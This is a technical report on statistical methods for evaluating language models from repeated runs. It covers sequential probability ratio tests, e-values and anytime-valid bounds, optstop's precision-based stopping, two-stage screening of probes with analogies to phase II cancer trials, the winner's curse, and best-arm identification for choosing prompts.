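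Discarding runs is a different fault from stopping early, and the stopping rule principle doesn't excuse it, because the principle concerns the evidence in *all* the data collected. Suppose the researcher's three blocks score 1/3, 2/3 and 3/3, in that order. If she reports all nine runs as 6/9, a Bayesian can ignore her reason for stopping and, under a uniform prior, give the next run a 64% chance of success. If she reports only the last block, the same calculation gives 80%. The likelihood ratio also changes direction, since 3/3 favours a success rate of 0.9 over 0.5 by 5.8 to 1, whereas 6/9 favours 0.5 over 0.9 by 3.7 to 1.

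Readers who know only that a model passed, and what the stopping rule was, can still work out how strong the evidence is. Suppose a model passes if it succeeds three times in a row within ten runs. A model with a success rate of 0.9 per run would pass 99.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5 would pass 51% of the time, so a pass favours the higher rate by only about 2 to 1. Readers who don't know the rule will mistake the pass for an ordinary 3/3, which is stronger evidence.

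Stopping when the results look good is easy to do with language models and hard to detect. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that another trial with human subjects requires recruitment, payment and time, whereas another run of a model takes seconds and costs pennies. Researchers can rerun a prompt, or filter its outputs, until the answers match what they expected, and published papers often don't show that this happened. Software can also discard results automatically if it retries a request after a refusal or an unreadable answer and saves only the last attempt. Vaccaro proposes that researchers register their retry limits and exclusion rules before collecting data, and disclose the pilot runs that shaped the final prompt.

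## Stopping rules that stay valid after every run

A researcher can check the results after every run without raising her error rate if her stopping rule accounts for these repeated checks from the start. Statisticians developed such rules for industrial quality control in the 1940s. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes the *sequential probability ratio test*, a method for choosing between two possible rates by weighing the evidence after each observation.

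### Wald's sequential test

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the model flags the planted error 90% of the time or only half the time. She keeps a running likelihood ratio for 0.9 against 0.5, which starts at 1. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a failure by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. She stops and chooses 0.9 if the ratio reaches an upper limit A, or stops and chooses 0.5 if it falls to a lower limit B. Wald's limits are

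$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

where α is the risk of choosing 0.9 when the true rate is 0.5, and β is the risk of the opposite mistake. If she accepts a 5% risk of each, A is 19 and B is 1/19, or about 0.053.

Five successes in a row bring the ratio to 18.9, just short of the limit, so she needs six in a row. Two failures at the start bring it down to 0.04 and end the experiment. Later, each failure cancels nearly three successes.

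| Failures so far | Choose 0.9 when successes reach | Choose 0.5 if successes are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | – |
| 1 | 8 | – |
| 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 19 | 8 |

The upper limit caps the risk of wrongly choosing 0.9 because every sequence that reaches it is at least 19 times as probable at a rate of 0.9 as at 0.5. The total probability of those sequences can't exceed 1 at 0.9, so it can't exceed 1/19, or 5.3%, at 0.5. The actual risks are lower because the ratio usually jumps past the limit. Adding up the probabilities of the possible sequences gives a 3.4% risk of wrongly choosing 0.9 and a 3% risk of wrongly choosing 0.5.

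The experiment takes 8.6 runs on average if the true success rate is 0.9, and 6.5 if it is 0.5. A test with a fixed number of runs needs 13, with a pass threshold of ten successes, to keep both risks below 5%. In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948), Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average at either of the two success rates.

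*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's sequential test to agents that may have got worse after an update. In its example, the agent should pass 90% of the time, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. The paper reports that a fixed test needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test needs an average of about 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 looks too low, because Wald's formula gives an average of about 54 trials in both cases, and no test with those error rates can have a lower average. The sequential test therefore saves about half the trials, whether or not the agent has got worse.

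The guarantee covers only the two rates the researcher picked. If a model's true rate is 0.7, she will choose 0.9 about 40% of the time, after 12 runs on average. Choosing 0.9 therefore gives her good evidence against 0.5, but it doesn't establish that the rate is 0.9. Wald's companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), ties each risk to a value the researcher selects. She should select values at which a mistake would matter.

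Three runs can be enough to choose between two rates that are far apart, such as 0.8 and 0.2. The tester multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 after each success and divides it by 4 after each failure. Two successes give 16 and three give 64, so she stops once either outcome leads by three. This can happen at 3/3, or at 4/5 after a start of 2/3. If the true rate is 0.2, she wrongly chooses 0.8 in one of 65 experiments on average, and she needs an average of 4.8 runs. But a model with a rate of 0.5 is equally likely to end up on either side, so three successes are enough only if she can already rule out the rates in the middle.

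### Betting against a rate

Wald's ratio also describes how a bettor's money grows or shrinks over a series of bets. Suppose a sceptic claims that the model flags the error no more than half the time. The researcher starts with one unit of play money and, before each run, bets some of it at even odds that the run will succeed. If she always stakes 80% of her money, a success multiplies her money by 1.8 and a failure by 0.2, as in the test of 0.9 against 0.5. If the sceptic is right, she can't expect to make a profit, so a large profit is evidence that he is wrong.

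The same game works against any claimed rate q. If x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, each run multiplies her money by

$$1 + \lambda(x - q), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1/q$$

where λ sets the size of the stake. If the true rate is q, the average of x is q, and the average multiplier is exactly 1. If the true rate is lower, the average is below 1.

Her money at any point is an *e-value*, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CELEUS*, a method for evaluating language models on benchmarks, give the definition for a whole series of runs. An *e-process* starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an average of at most 1 whenever the experimenter stops, provided that she bases the decision only on what she has seen so far. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a process seldom gets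 large:

$$P\left(\text{the e-process ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right) \le \alpha$$

For α = 5%, the limit is 20. Suppose the researcher plans to stop as soon as she has 20 units. If her chance of getting there were more than one in 20, her average holding when she stopped would be above 1, which is impossible in a game that isn't in her favour. She can therefore check her money after every run and reject the sceptic's claim if it reaches 20. She can also stop early for any reason, or resume next month with a new budget. A bound or test that stays valid however she decides when to stop is called *anytime-valid*.

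Three successes in three runs give odds of at most 8 to 1 against a success rate of 0.5, even when the evidence is measured by betting. A bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and stakes everything on success each time doubles her money after each success and ends with 8. Fair bets can't pay more than this, because three successes have a probability of 1/8 at that rate, and a larger payout would make her average final amount greater than 1.

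The cautious alternative is to split the starting money evenly across all possible success rates and bet on each. This is equivalent to betting before each run according to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives success a probability of 1/2 on the first run, 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two, and so on.

| Strategy against a rate of 0.5 | Money after 3/3 | Successes in a row to reach 20 | Runs to reach 20 with one failure |
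|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | 8 | 5 | never |
| Bet on a rate of 0.9 | 5.8 | 6 | 9 |
| Spread evenly over all rates | 2 | 8 | 12 |

Staking everything is the old 5/5 plan in another form, since a single failure leaves the researcher with nothing. A plan that requires a perfect record is already safe to check after every run. Strategies that stake less gain less from a perfect record but can recover from a failure.

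The researcher can change her stake as she learns, but she has to set it before she sees the next result. If she excludes a run from the bet after seeing it fail, Ville's inequality no longer applies.

### A lower bound after every run

To bound the success rate, the researcher can play the game against every possible rate at once and keep the rates against which she has less than 20 units. These rates form an interval, and the series of intervals, one after each run, is called a *confidence sequence*. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval comes with that guarantee only if the number of runs is chosen in advance.

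If she spreads her money evenly over all alternative rates, her holding against q after k successes in n runs is

$$M_n(q) = \frac{\int_0^1 p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,dp}{q^k(1-q)^{n-k}}$$

When every run succeeds, k = n and the integral is 1/(n + 1), so the holding is 1/((n + 1)qⁿ). Setting this equal to 20 gives the lower bound

$$q = \left(\frac{0.05}{n+1}\right)^{1/n}$$

The bound for a fixed number of runs is 0.05^(1/n), without the extra factor of n + 1 that allows her to stop at any time. After three successes in three runs, the lower bound is 0.232, compared with 0.368 if she had fixed the number of runs at three in advance. To show that the rate is above 0.9, she needs 69 successes in a row instead of 29.

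She can often manage with fewer runs. An even spread puts some of her money on rates below q, and those bets can't help her raise the lower bound. If she spreads her money evenly over only the rates above q, she needs 43 successes in a row to show that the rate is above 0.9. If she has a good idea of the true rate beforehand, she can bet everything on it. Betting everything on 0.9 gives a lower bound of 0.9 × 0.05^(1/n) after n straight successes, though this bound can never exceed 0.9.

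| Result | Number of runs fixed in advance | Anytime, bet on 0.9 | Anytime, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | 0.368 | 0.332 | 0.232 |
| 10/10 | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| 30/30 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.807 |
| 100/100 | 0.970 | 0.873 | 0.927 |

She has to choose one of these strategies before the first run. If she tried several and reported the highest bound, her risk of error would be above 5%.

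Because all the intervals hold at the same time, she can keep the highest lower bound she has reached. If she gets 10/10 and then two failures, she can still quote the lower bound of 0.583 that the even spread gave after the tenth run. *CELEUS* does the same by taking the overlap of all the intervals so far. This is valid as long as the underlying rate stays constant. A string of failures after a perfect start could mean that the provider has changed the model, in which case the earlier bound applies only to the old model.

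### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Wald's test and e-values suit a researcher who wants to support or reject a claim. Someone who only wants to know how often the model shows the behaviour may prefer to stop when the estimate is precise enough. Pilditch's tool for the UK AI Security Institute, optstop, does this by calculating a Bayesian credible interval as the results arrive and stopping when

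$$\theta_U - \theta_L < \delta$$

where θ_L and θ_U are the ends of the interval and δ is the width that the evaluator will accept. In the main validation, δ was 0.05, or about 2.5 percentage points on either side, with 97% intervals. If the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking, a fallback rule can also end the evaluation.

The tool applies these rules both to single questions and to whole groups of questions. The savings of 57% to 97% in that validation probably came mostly from the groups, because each setting had about 200 questions with ten runs each, and ten runs are too few to determine the rate for one question to within 2.5 points. Under optstop's formula for single questions, reaching that precision would take nearly 60 runs even with a perfect record, and about 1,900 if the rate were 0.5. The savings also depend on δ. In another test with 1,500 planned trials,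 the tool stopped after 117 with a tolerance of 0.2 and after 608 with 0.05.

The formula for single questions is generous to unanimous results. After s successes in n runs, with an observed rate p̂ = s/n, the tool uses the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\left(\max(\gamma\hat p,\ 0.5)+s,\ \ \max(\gamma(1-\hat p),\ 0.5)+n-s\right), \qquad \gamma = 2e^{-n/10}$$

After 3/3, this gives a 97% interval from about 0.50 to 1, although the exact 95% interval starts at 0.292. The starting assumption depends on p̂, so the formula in effect uses some of the evidence twice. Pilditch acknowledges that this assumption isn't a true prior and that the usual Bayesian argument for ignoring the stopping rule therefore doesn't apply. He argues that the assumption has little influence by the time an interval is narrow enough to stop. That is reasonable for a question with 60 runs, but it doesn't help someone who reads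 the interval after three.

For groups of questions, the tool uses a hierarchical model with a fixed prior. Pilditch tested it on simulated data and found that its 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. These simulations used fixed numbers of questions and runs, so early stopping didn't cause the shortfall. It probably arose because the interval describes the average rate over the sampled questions, whereas the simulation compared it with the average over the population they came from. Differences between questions contributed exactly as much variance as the noise from ten runs of each. An interval that leaves out half the variance would contain the true average about 82% of the time, close to what he observed. An evaluator who cares only about the sampled questions may therefore find the interval adequate, but one who wants to generalise to other questions needs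 a wider interval.

When every simulated question had a rate of exactly 0 or exactly 1, none of the intervals contained the true value, because the model restricts each question's rate to between 0.0025 and 0.9975. The estimates were off by only 0.007 on average, which is harmless for a benchmark score but more serious for a claim that a behaviour never happens.

The tool's stricter standard for estimated rates below 1% may not take effect if the estimate is too high. In a simulation with a rate of about 1%, the version without the stricter standard stopped after 120 trials. It estimated 2.7%, although the actual proportion in the data was 0.65%. The version with the stricter standard continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%, but that simulation applied the standard to all estimates below 10%. Under the default limit of 1%, an estimate of 2.7% would not trigger the standard, so the tool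 might still have stopped at 120 trials.

Pilditch includes no matching precaution near 100%, reasoning that rare failures matter less when the aim is to measure something a model can clearly do. Someone who wants to show that a safeguard almost never fails needs to catch those rare failures, and should score each one as a "success" so that the precaution applies.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* suggests an even less formal rule, which is to add runs only until the estimated failure rate stabilises. This rule can also miss rare failures, because the estimate stays at zero until the first failure appears and so looks stable from the start.

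Large evaluations can also check the results in batches. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) adapt a method from clinical trials in which the evaluator looks at the data a planned number of times and uses the same stricter threshold at each look. Using records for 206 models that work with images and text, they found that an evaluator who accepts an interval of ±2.5 points could skip 80% of the examples. The method relies on a normal approximation and batches of about 100 examples, so it doesn't suit a probe with ten runs.

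### Recent work on language models

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, also use bets, but to test whether a particular answer is the model's most common one. This matters for systems that ask a model the same question many times and take a vote. An answer given in only 30% of runs can still be the most common if the other runs are spread over many alternatives.

The experimenter names the answer before sampling and sets a limit ε on the risk of a false certificate. The method splits that risk equally between three possible errors. If ε is 5%, each gets a third, so the amount of money needed rises from 20 units to 60. One bet compares the named answer with its closest rival so far:

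$$(1+\lambda)^{N(\text{named answer})}\,(1-\lambda)^{N(\text{rival})}$$

where N is the number of times each has appeared. In practice, the method averages over several values of λ. A second series of bets gives a lower bound L on the rate of the named answer. The third part deals with the possibility that the most common answer hasn't appeared yet. An answer with rate u stays unseen for t runs with probability (1 − u)ᵗ, and the method takes the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most ε/3 as an upper bound U on any unseen answer. After 12 runs, U is still about 0.35. The experimenter stops and certifies the named answer when the first bet reaches 60 and L is greater than U.

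On ER-REASON, a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, the method certified an answer from Qwen3-30B in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 runs on average. When Ota and colleagues deliberately named the second most common answer, the rate of false certificates was at most 5.2%, consistent with the 5% limit. The method needs far more runs when the top answers are almost equally common. In a simulation meant to resemble typical model output, it needed about 234 runs on average for the cases it certified within 512 runs. A certificate doesn't show that the answer is correct, and the 5% limit doesn't hold if the experimenter waits to see which answer is ahead before naming it.

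Most other work on sequential evaluation aims to reduce the number of questions scored rather than the number of repeated runs. *CELEUS* chooses which benchmark questions to score next and uses a cheaper model's predictions for the rest. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer scored questions than the methods it was compared with. But it treats the model's result on each question as fixed, so its interval doesn't include the variation between runs. The size of the benchmark also limits how precisely it can estimate performance on new questions. With 1,000 questions and half of the 5% error allowance reserved for generalising to new ones, the method adds 4.7 percentage points to each side of the interval even after scoring every question.

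Choosing questions cleverly may not help much. In a preliminary version of *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) compared several ways of selecting the next question and found that picking at random was sometimes the best. To avoid bias, a method has to give extra weight to any question it was unlikely to select. A single such question can then cause a large loss, so the bets have to be small and the money grows slowly. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values for a different purpose, to test whether a system has any failure modes while auditors choose their test cases as they go.

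Gao's *Deadline-Valid Replay* shows how little evidence can support a difference on a leaderboard. Gao replayed recorded outputs from Qwen2.5 models to compare ways of answering under a time limit, such as giving one quick answer or sampling several. The leading method varied with the task and the deadline. But the largest e-value in the study was 3.675, far below 20, and the two methods in that comparison differed on only three of 120 prompts in whether they gave a correct answer in time.

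Those three prompts were too few to settle the matter. If the methods are equally good, each of the three is as likely to favour one as the other, so the calculation is the same as for 3/3 against a rate of 0.5, and the e-value can't exceed 8. Spreading the bets evenly over all stakes would give 3.75 if all three prompts favoured the same method, so that is probably what happened. The other 117 prompts contributed nothing. Correcting for all the comparisons in the study would have raised the threshold to 1,440, and reaching that takes at least 11 prompts like those three, all favouring the same method.

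### A rule for a small team

A small team can use the bet on 0.9 with a pen and a calculator. Before the first run, it writes down the probe, the criterion and the following rule for the claim that the model shows the behaviour more than half the time:

1. Start at 1. Multiply by 1.8 after each success and by 0.2 after each failure.
2. Stop and make the claim if the number reaches 20.
3. Stop without making the claim if the number falls to 0.05, or after 30 runs.
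4. Count every run, including those that crash, as the criterion says.

If the true rate is 0.5, the team will wrongly make the claim 3.4% of the time. It will make the claim about 37% of the time if the rate is 0.7, and about 97% of the time if the rate is 0.9.

Suppose the planted-error probe produces two successes, a failure and then six more successes. The team calculates each lower bound by finding the rate q at which the same bet on 0.9 would have earned exactly 20 units. The last column shows the highest lower bound so far.

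| Run | Result | Running number | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 1.80 | 0.045 |
| 2 | success | 3.24 | 0.201 |
| 3 | failure | 0.65 | 0.201 |
| 4 | success | 1.17 | 0.201 |
| 5 | success | 2.10 | 0.258 |
| 6 | success | 3.78 | 0.339 |
| 7 | success | 6.80 | 0.406 |
| 8 | success | 12.2 | 0.461 |
| 9 | success | 22.0 | 0.507 |

The team stops at run 9 and reports eight successes in nine runs, the stopping rule, and a 95% lower bound of 0.507. If it had fixed the number of runs at nine, the same result would have given a bound of 0.571. The stopping rule gives a weaker bound, but with it the team could have stopped after six runs if all had succeeded, or after two if both had failed.

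If someone later asks for more runs, the team can carry on from 22.0 without withdrawing the claim. It can also ignore the lower limit of 0.05 and continue up to 30 runs, because the 5% guarantee depends only on the upper limit. It can't drop the failure in run 3 or start again at 1 after a bad beginning.

For a more demanding claim, the team replaces 0.5 with the rate it wants to exceed, p₀, and 0.9 with the rate it expects, p₁. A success then multiplies the number by p₁/p₀ and a failure by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). If the team expects a rate of 0.95 and wants to show that it is above 0.8, it needs 18 successes in a row, or 26 successes in 27 runs. If the team expects 0.98 and wants to show that the rate is above 0.9, it needs 36 in a row, so it should raise the limit of 30 runs.

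## Screening many candidates and spending more runs on the promising ones

The rule for a small team assumes that the team already has a probe worth testing. Often a researcher has many candidates and doesn't know which will show the behaviour. She might, for example, doctor 100 financial reports to find out which errors the model notices. Running each one 30 times would take 3,000 runs, and most of those would go to probes that already looked unpromising after three runs. She can save runs by working in two stages. In *screening*, she runs every candidate a few times. In *confirmation*, she makes fresh runs of the candidates that did well and judges them on those.

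### A worked example with 100 probes

Suppose the model flags the error 90% of the time in 10 of the reports and 30% of the time in the other 90. The researcher wants to find the 10 reliable probes, so she runs every probe three times, which takes 300 runs, and keeps those that score 3/3. A reliable probe does so with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and an unreliable one with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. On average she keeps 7.3 reliable probes and 2.4 unreliable ones, so a quarter of her 9.7 unanimous results come from unreliable probes.

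She then runs each of these probes seven more times and requires at least six successes. A reliable probe passes with probability

$$0.9^7 + 7 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^6 = 0.850$$

and an unreliable one with probability 0.3⁷ + 7 × 0.7 × 0.3⁶ = 0.0038. She ends up with 6.2 reliable probes and 0.01 unreliable ones, which means that an unreliable probe would get through in about one such project in a hundred. Confirmation takes 9.7 × 7 = 68 runs, for a total of about 368, whereas ten runs of every probe would take 1,000.

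But she loses nearly four of the ten probes she was looking for, 2.7 in screening and 1.1 in confirmation. She can keep more of them by relaxing either rule.

| Needed in screening | Needed in confirmation | Total runs | Reliable probes kept, of 10 | Unreliable probes kept, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | no confirmation | 300 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 3/3 | 6/7 | 368 | 6.2 | 0.01 |
| 2/3 | 6/7 | 504 | 8.3 | 0.07 |
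| 2/3 | 5/7 | 504 | 9.5 | 0.56 |
| no screening | 8/10 | 1,000 | 9.3 | 0.14 |

If she admits probes that pass at least two of three runs, 29 candidates go on to confirmation instead of 10. Most of the 29 are unreliable, but the seven fresh runs remove nearly all of the unreliable ones. If she also accepts probes that pass five of those seven runs, she uses half as many runs as the 1,000-run plan and finds as many reliable probes, though about half the time she lets in an unreliable one.

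Passing at 6/7 is weaker evidence than the example suggests, because the researcher doesn't know that every probe's rate is either 0.9 or 0.3. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the rate for 6/7 is 0.48. To claim that a surviving probe's rate is above 0.8, she still needs the longer series of runs that any other probe would need.

### How many unanimous results are false

The quarter of false leads in the example depends on two things that three runs of one probe can't reveal: how common reliable probes are among the candidates, and how often the other probes succeed. If a fraction π of the candidates have rate 0.9 and the rest have rate r, the false share of the 3/3 results is

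$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,r^3}{(1-\pi)\,r^3 + \pi \times 0.9^3}$$

The table shows this share before and after a confirmation round that requires 6/7.

| Reliable probes among the candidates | False share of 3/3, others at 0.3 | After confirmation | False share of 3/3, others at 0.5 | After confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 15% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 25% | 0.15% | 61% | 10% |
| 1% | 79% | 1.6% | 94% | 56% |

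When only one probe in a hundred is reliable, most 3/3 results come from unreliable probes, even though each unreliable probe has only a 2.7% chance of scoring 3/3. A researcher who generates thousands of speculative prompts by machine may well have a share of reliable probes this low. Someone who tests a few prompts that already worked on a similar model is probably closer to the top row. Seven confirmation runs are plenty if unreliable probes succeed 30% of the time, but too few if they succeed half the time and reliable probes are rare.

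The first round gives some evidence about which case applies. In the example, the model succeeds in 36% of all screening runs. If every probe had that rate, the researcher would expect 100 × 0.36³, or 4.7, unanimous successes. She gets about twice as many, which suggests that some probes have higher success rates than others. If she had found only four or five, chance alone could have explained them.

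### The winner's curse

In the example, the probes that pass screening have a 100% success rate in the first round because the researcher chose them for it. Their average underlying rate is (7.3 × 0.9 + 2.4 × 0.3)/9.7, or 75%, so she should expect that rate in fresh runs. If only one candidate in a hundred were reliable, the probes that scored 3/3 would have an average underlying rate of 43%. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

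The fall from 100% to 75% can happen without any change in the model. A researcher who doesn't expect it may conclude that the provider has altered the model or that her prompt has stopped working, and start looking for a cause.

Adding the screening runs to the confirmation runs brings back part of the overestimate. An unreliable probe with a true success rate of 30% that passes screening with 3/3 will average 2.1 successes in its seven fresh runs, so its combined score will average 51%. It needs only five successes in those seven runs to reach at least 8/10, which happens 2.9% of the time, whereas the same probe run ten times without screening reaches at least 8/10 only 0.16% of the time. The ordinary binomial formula assumes no screening, so a reader who applies it to the combined score will use the second figure when the first is correct.

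She can use all ten runs if her analysis accounts for the selection. One way is to calculate error rates for the whole procedure, including the probes that dropped out. Another is to give each probe a prior that reflects how rare reliable ones are. In the example, the prior odds that a candidate is reliable are 1 to 9. A 3/3 result multiplies them by 27 and a 6/7 result by another 104, which gives odds of about 312 to 1. A default prior won't correct for the selection, because it doesn't reflect how rare reliable probes are. After any 3/3, a uniform prior gives an 80% chance of success in the next run, which is close to the true chance in the example but nearly double it when only one probe in a hundred is reliable. Using only the fresh runs is simpler because it requires no assumption about how many probes are reliable.

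Even fresh runs overestimate the rate if the researcher reports only the probes that pass. Reliable probes have a true rate of 90%, but those that pass at 6/7 or better average 94% in the confirmation runs. She can avoid this by reporting the confirmation results of every probe that entered that stage, or by doing another set of runs for the few whose exact rate matters.

### Two-stage trials in medicine

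Cancer researchers worked out the statistics of screening because they had too few patients to test every drug thoroughly. In a phase II trial, they give a drug to a few dozen patients, usually without a comparison group, and count how many patients' tumours shrink. A drug that does well can go on to a phase III trial, a large randomised comparison with the standard treatment. In this report's terms, the drug corresponds to a probe, each patient to a run, and a shrinking tumour to a success.

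Edmund Gehan proposed an early two-stage plan in *The determination of the number of patients required* (1961). In its most common form, doctors treat 14 patients and drop the drug if none responds. A drug that works in at least 20% of patients would fail in all 14 at most 4.4% of the time, since 0.8¹⁴ = 0.044. If any patient responds, they treat more patients, often 11, to estimate the response rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

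Gehan's rule rarely discards a useful drug, but it lets many poor ones through. A drug that works in only 5% of patients has a 51% chance of at least one response in 14, as Richard Simon notes in *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (1989). Gehan's rule also has no test at the end to decide whether the drug deserves a phase III trial. Grayling and Mander (2019), in *Re-formulating Gehan’s design as a flexible two-stage single-arm trial*, give this as the reason Simon's designs replaced it. But they also found 52 papers since 2008 that reported using Gehan's method or a modified version.

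Simon's designs start from two response rates, one too low to be interesting and one high enough to be worth pursuing. The researcher sets limits on the risks of accepting a drug with the low rate and of rejecting one with the high rate. Simon searched by computer for the two-stage plan that meets these limits and treats the fewest patients on average when the drug has the low rate. A trial can end early only because of bad results. He argues that when a drug works, doctors usually want to study more patients to measure how well it works.

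One of the published designs separates a rate of 0.7 from a rate of 0.9:

1. Treat six patients, and stop if four or fewer respond.
2. Otherwise treat 21 more, and reject the drug if 22 or fewer of the 27 respond.

The risk of accepting a drug with a rate of 0.7 is 4.9%, and the risk of rejecting one with a rate of 0.9 is 19.6%. If the drug has the lower rate, the trial has a 58% chance of stopping after six patients, so it uses 14.8 patients on average. A one-stage trial needs 28 patients to keep the risks below the same limits of 5% and 20%.

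*Alternating dose-dense chemotherapy in patients* describes a trial that used such a plan to test whether a drug combination for advanced germ cell tumours had a complete response rate nearer 30% or 50%. The trial would stop after 22 patients if seven or fewer had a complete response, and otherwise continue to 46. The plan limited each kind of error to 10% and gave the trial a 67% chance of ending early if the true rate was 30%.

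A researcher can apply one of the designs in Simon's tables to probes, but its error rates are for one drug at a time. Suppose 10 of her 100 probes have a rate of 0.9 and the other 90 have a rate of 0.7. A screen of three runs would be of little use, because about 31 of the 90 would score 3/3. Simon's design takes about 1,580 runs, compared with 2,800 for running every probe 28 times. On average, it keeps 8.0 of the 10 reliable probes and 4.4 of the other 90. More than a third of the probes it keeps therefore have the lower rate, even though each of the 90 had only a 4.9% chance of being kept.

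Simon's final decision combines the patients from both stages, which is legitimate because his error rates account for early stopping. The plain response rate doesn't account for it, so for a drug with a true rate of 70%, the combined rate averages 74% in trials that reach the second stage and 64% over all trials. The overall average is low because a trial that starts badly stops before later patients can raise its rate. Koyama notes in *Making Inference from a Simon's Two-stage Design in Phase II Clinical Trials* that these designs are popular mainly as a way to make decisions, and that researchers lack easy tools for calculating p-values and similar quantities afterwards.

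The winner's curse also appears in cancer research. In *Comparison of Outcomes of Phase II Studies and Subsequent Randomized Control Studies*, Zia, Siu and colleagues (2005) compared phase III trials of chemotherapy for advanced solid tumours with the phase II trials that preceded them. According to *A Review of Perspectives on the Use of Randomization*, they found that response rates for the same regimens were regularly lower in phase III than in phase II. The review also cites an estimate that 60% of regimens that looked promising in single-arm phase II trials failed to show superiority in phase III.

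The winner's curse doesn't fully explain either figure. Phase III trials often measure survival, and a drug can shrink tumours without lengthening lives. Mays (2006), reporting on the work of Zia and colleagues, also mentions that independent experts reviewed the scans in phase III but rarely did in phase II. Similarly, if an automated judge scores a language model's screening runs and a person reads the transcripts in confirmation, the success rate may fall because the judge was lenient as well as because the first round was lucky. Using the same scoring in both rounds, and having the person also read some screening transcripts, would separate the two effects.

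### Moving runs towards the leaders

With two stages, the researcher decides only once which candidates get more runs. She could instead decide after every run or every batch. Computer scientists call this the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after a gambler choosing which arm to pull in a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions. In one, the gambler wants to win as much as possible as she plays. In the other, *best-arm identification*, she only wants to find the best machine, however much she loses along the way. Testing probes or prompts is normally the second kind, so the paper argues against popular algorithms such as UCB, which were built to maximise winnings and which use too many pulls on the current favourite.

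In a *race*, every candidate gets runs in turn, and a candidate drops out once its upper confidence bound falls below the leader's lower bound. In *sequential halving*, the experimenter fixes the total number of runs in advance and splits them equally among the phases needed to halve the field down to one candidate. In each phase, the experimenter divides the runs equally among the remaining candidates, then drops the worse half. With 8 prompts and 240 runs, there are three phases of 80 runs. All eight prompts get 10 runs each, the best four get 20 more each, and the best two get another 40 each. The two finalists therefore get 70 runs each, compared with 30 if the runs were split equally among all eight prompts.

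*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) describes how the guarantees of these methods differ. A *fixed-confidence* race keeps the risk of naming the wrong winner below a chosen level, but the number of runs it will take isn't known beforehand, and it may never finish if two candidates are tied for the lead. Sequential halving has a *fixed budget*, so it always finishes, but its chance of picking the best candidate depends on how far apart the candidates are, which is unknown at the start. A third version accepts any candidate within a tolerance ε of the best, which prevents a race from using thousands of runs to resolve a difference too small to matter. By the usual normal approximation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.9 and 0.8 takes about 200 runs of each candidate, while the same chance for rates of 0.9 and 0.88 takes about 3,800.

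A race also needs confidence bounds that stay valid when checked after every run, with the error allowance divided among the candidates. Suppose the betting method is applied to 100 probes, and the chance of even one false claim must stay below 5%. Each probe then gets an allowance of 0.05%, which raises its threshold from 20 units to 2,000. Someone who stakes everything against a rate of 0.5 now needs 11 successes in a row instead of 5. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* uses e-values in this way to rank models from people's choices between pairs of outputs. It limits the chance of making any false ranking claim, whenever the experimenter stops, and uses a kind of tournament to choose new comparisons.

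Best-arm methods don't quite fit the 100-probe example, because they are designed to find one winner and the researcher wants all ten reliable probes. Sequential halving would have to eliminate nine of the ten. It would also take seven phases to get from 100 candidates to one, so it needs at least 700 runs to try each candidate once in the first phase. The two-stage plan is better suited to finding every probe above some rate. Best-arm methods make more sense for someone who has to choose one prompt for a product or one model to deploy.

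Spending more runs on the promising candidates can save effort. Shi and colleagues chose among candidate prompts for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 under a fixed budget, and found that sequential halving and a related method improved performance by 3% to 16% on average over simpler ways of choosing. The gains were larger when they also used the similarity between prompts, which let them use a result for one prompt to help predict results for others with nearly the same wording. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) also combined predictions across prompts with step-by-step elimination, and the prompts it chose came closer to the best available than those chosen by one of Shi and colleagues' methods. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025), a method for finding the best model needed fewer labelled examples than the strongest alternative on all 23 datasets, with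 savings from 14.9% to 81.8%.

The wide range in those savings is typical. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 119 papers on efficient evaluation and conclude that distinguishing models with similar scores may take almost the full benchmark. They also note that a fixed-budget method reallocates runs without reducing their number, and that some methods identify only a winner and give no usable score for the other models.

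The winning prompt's score also tends to be too high, an effect called the winner's curse. If eight prompts all have a true rate of 0.5 and get ten runs each, the best of them will score 72% on average. An experimenter who wants to quote a rate for the chosen prompt should therefore run it again after the selection.

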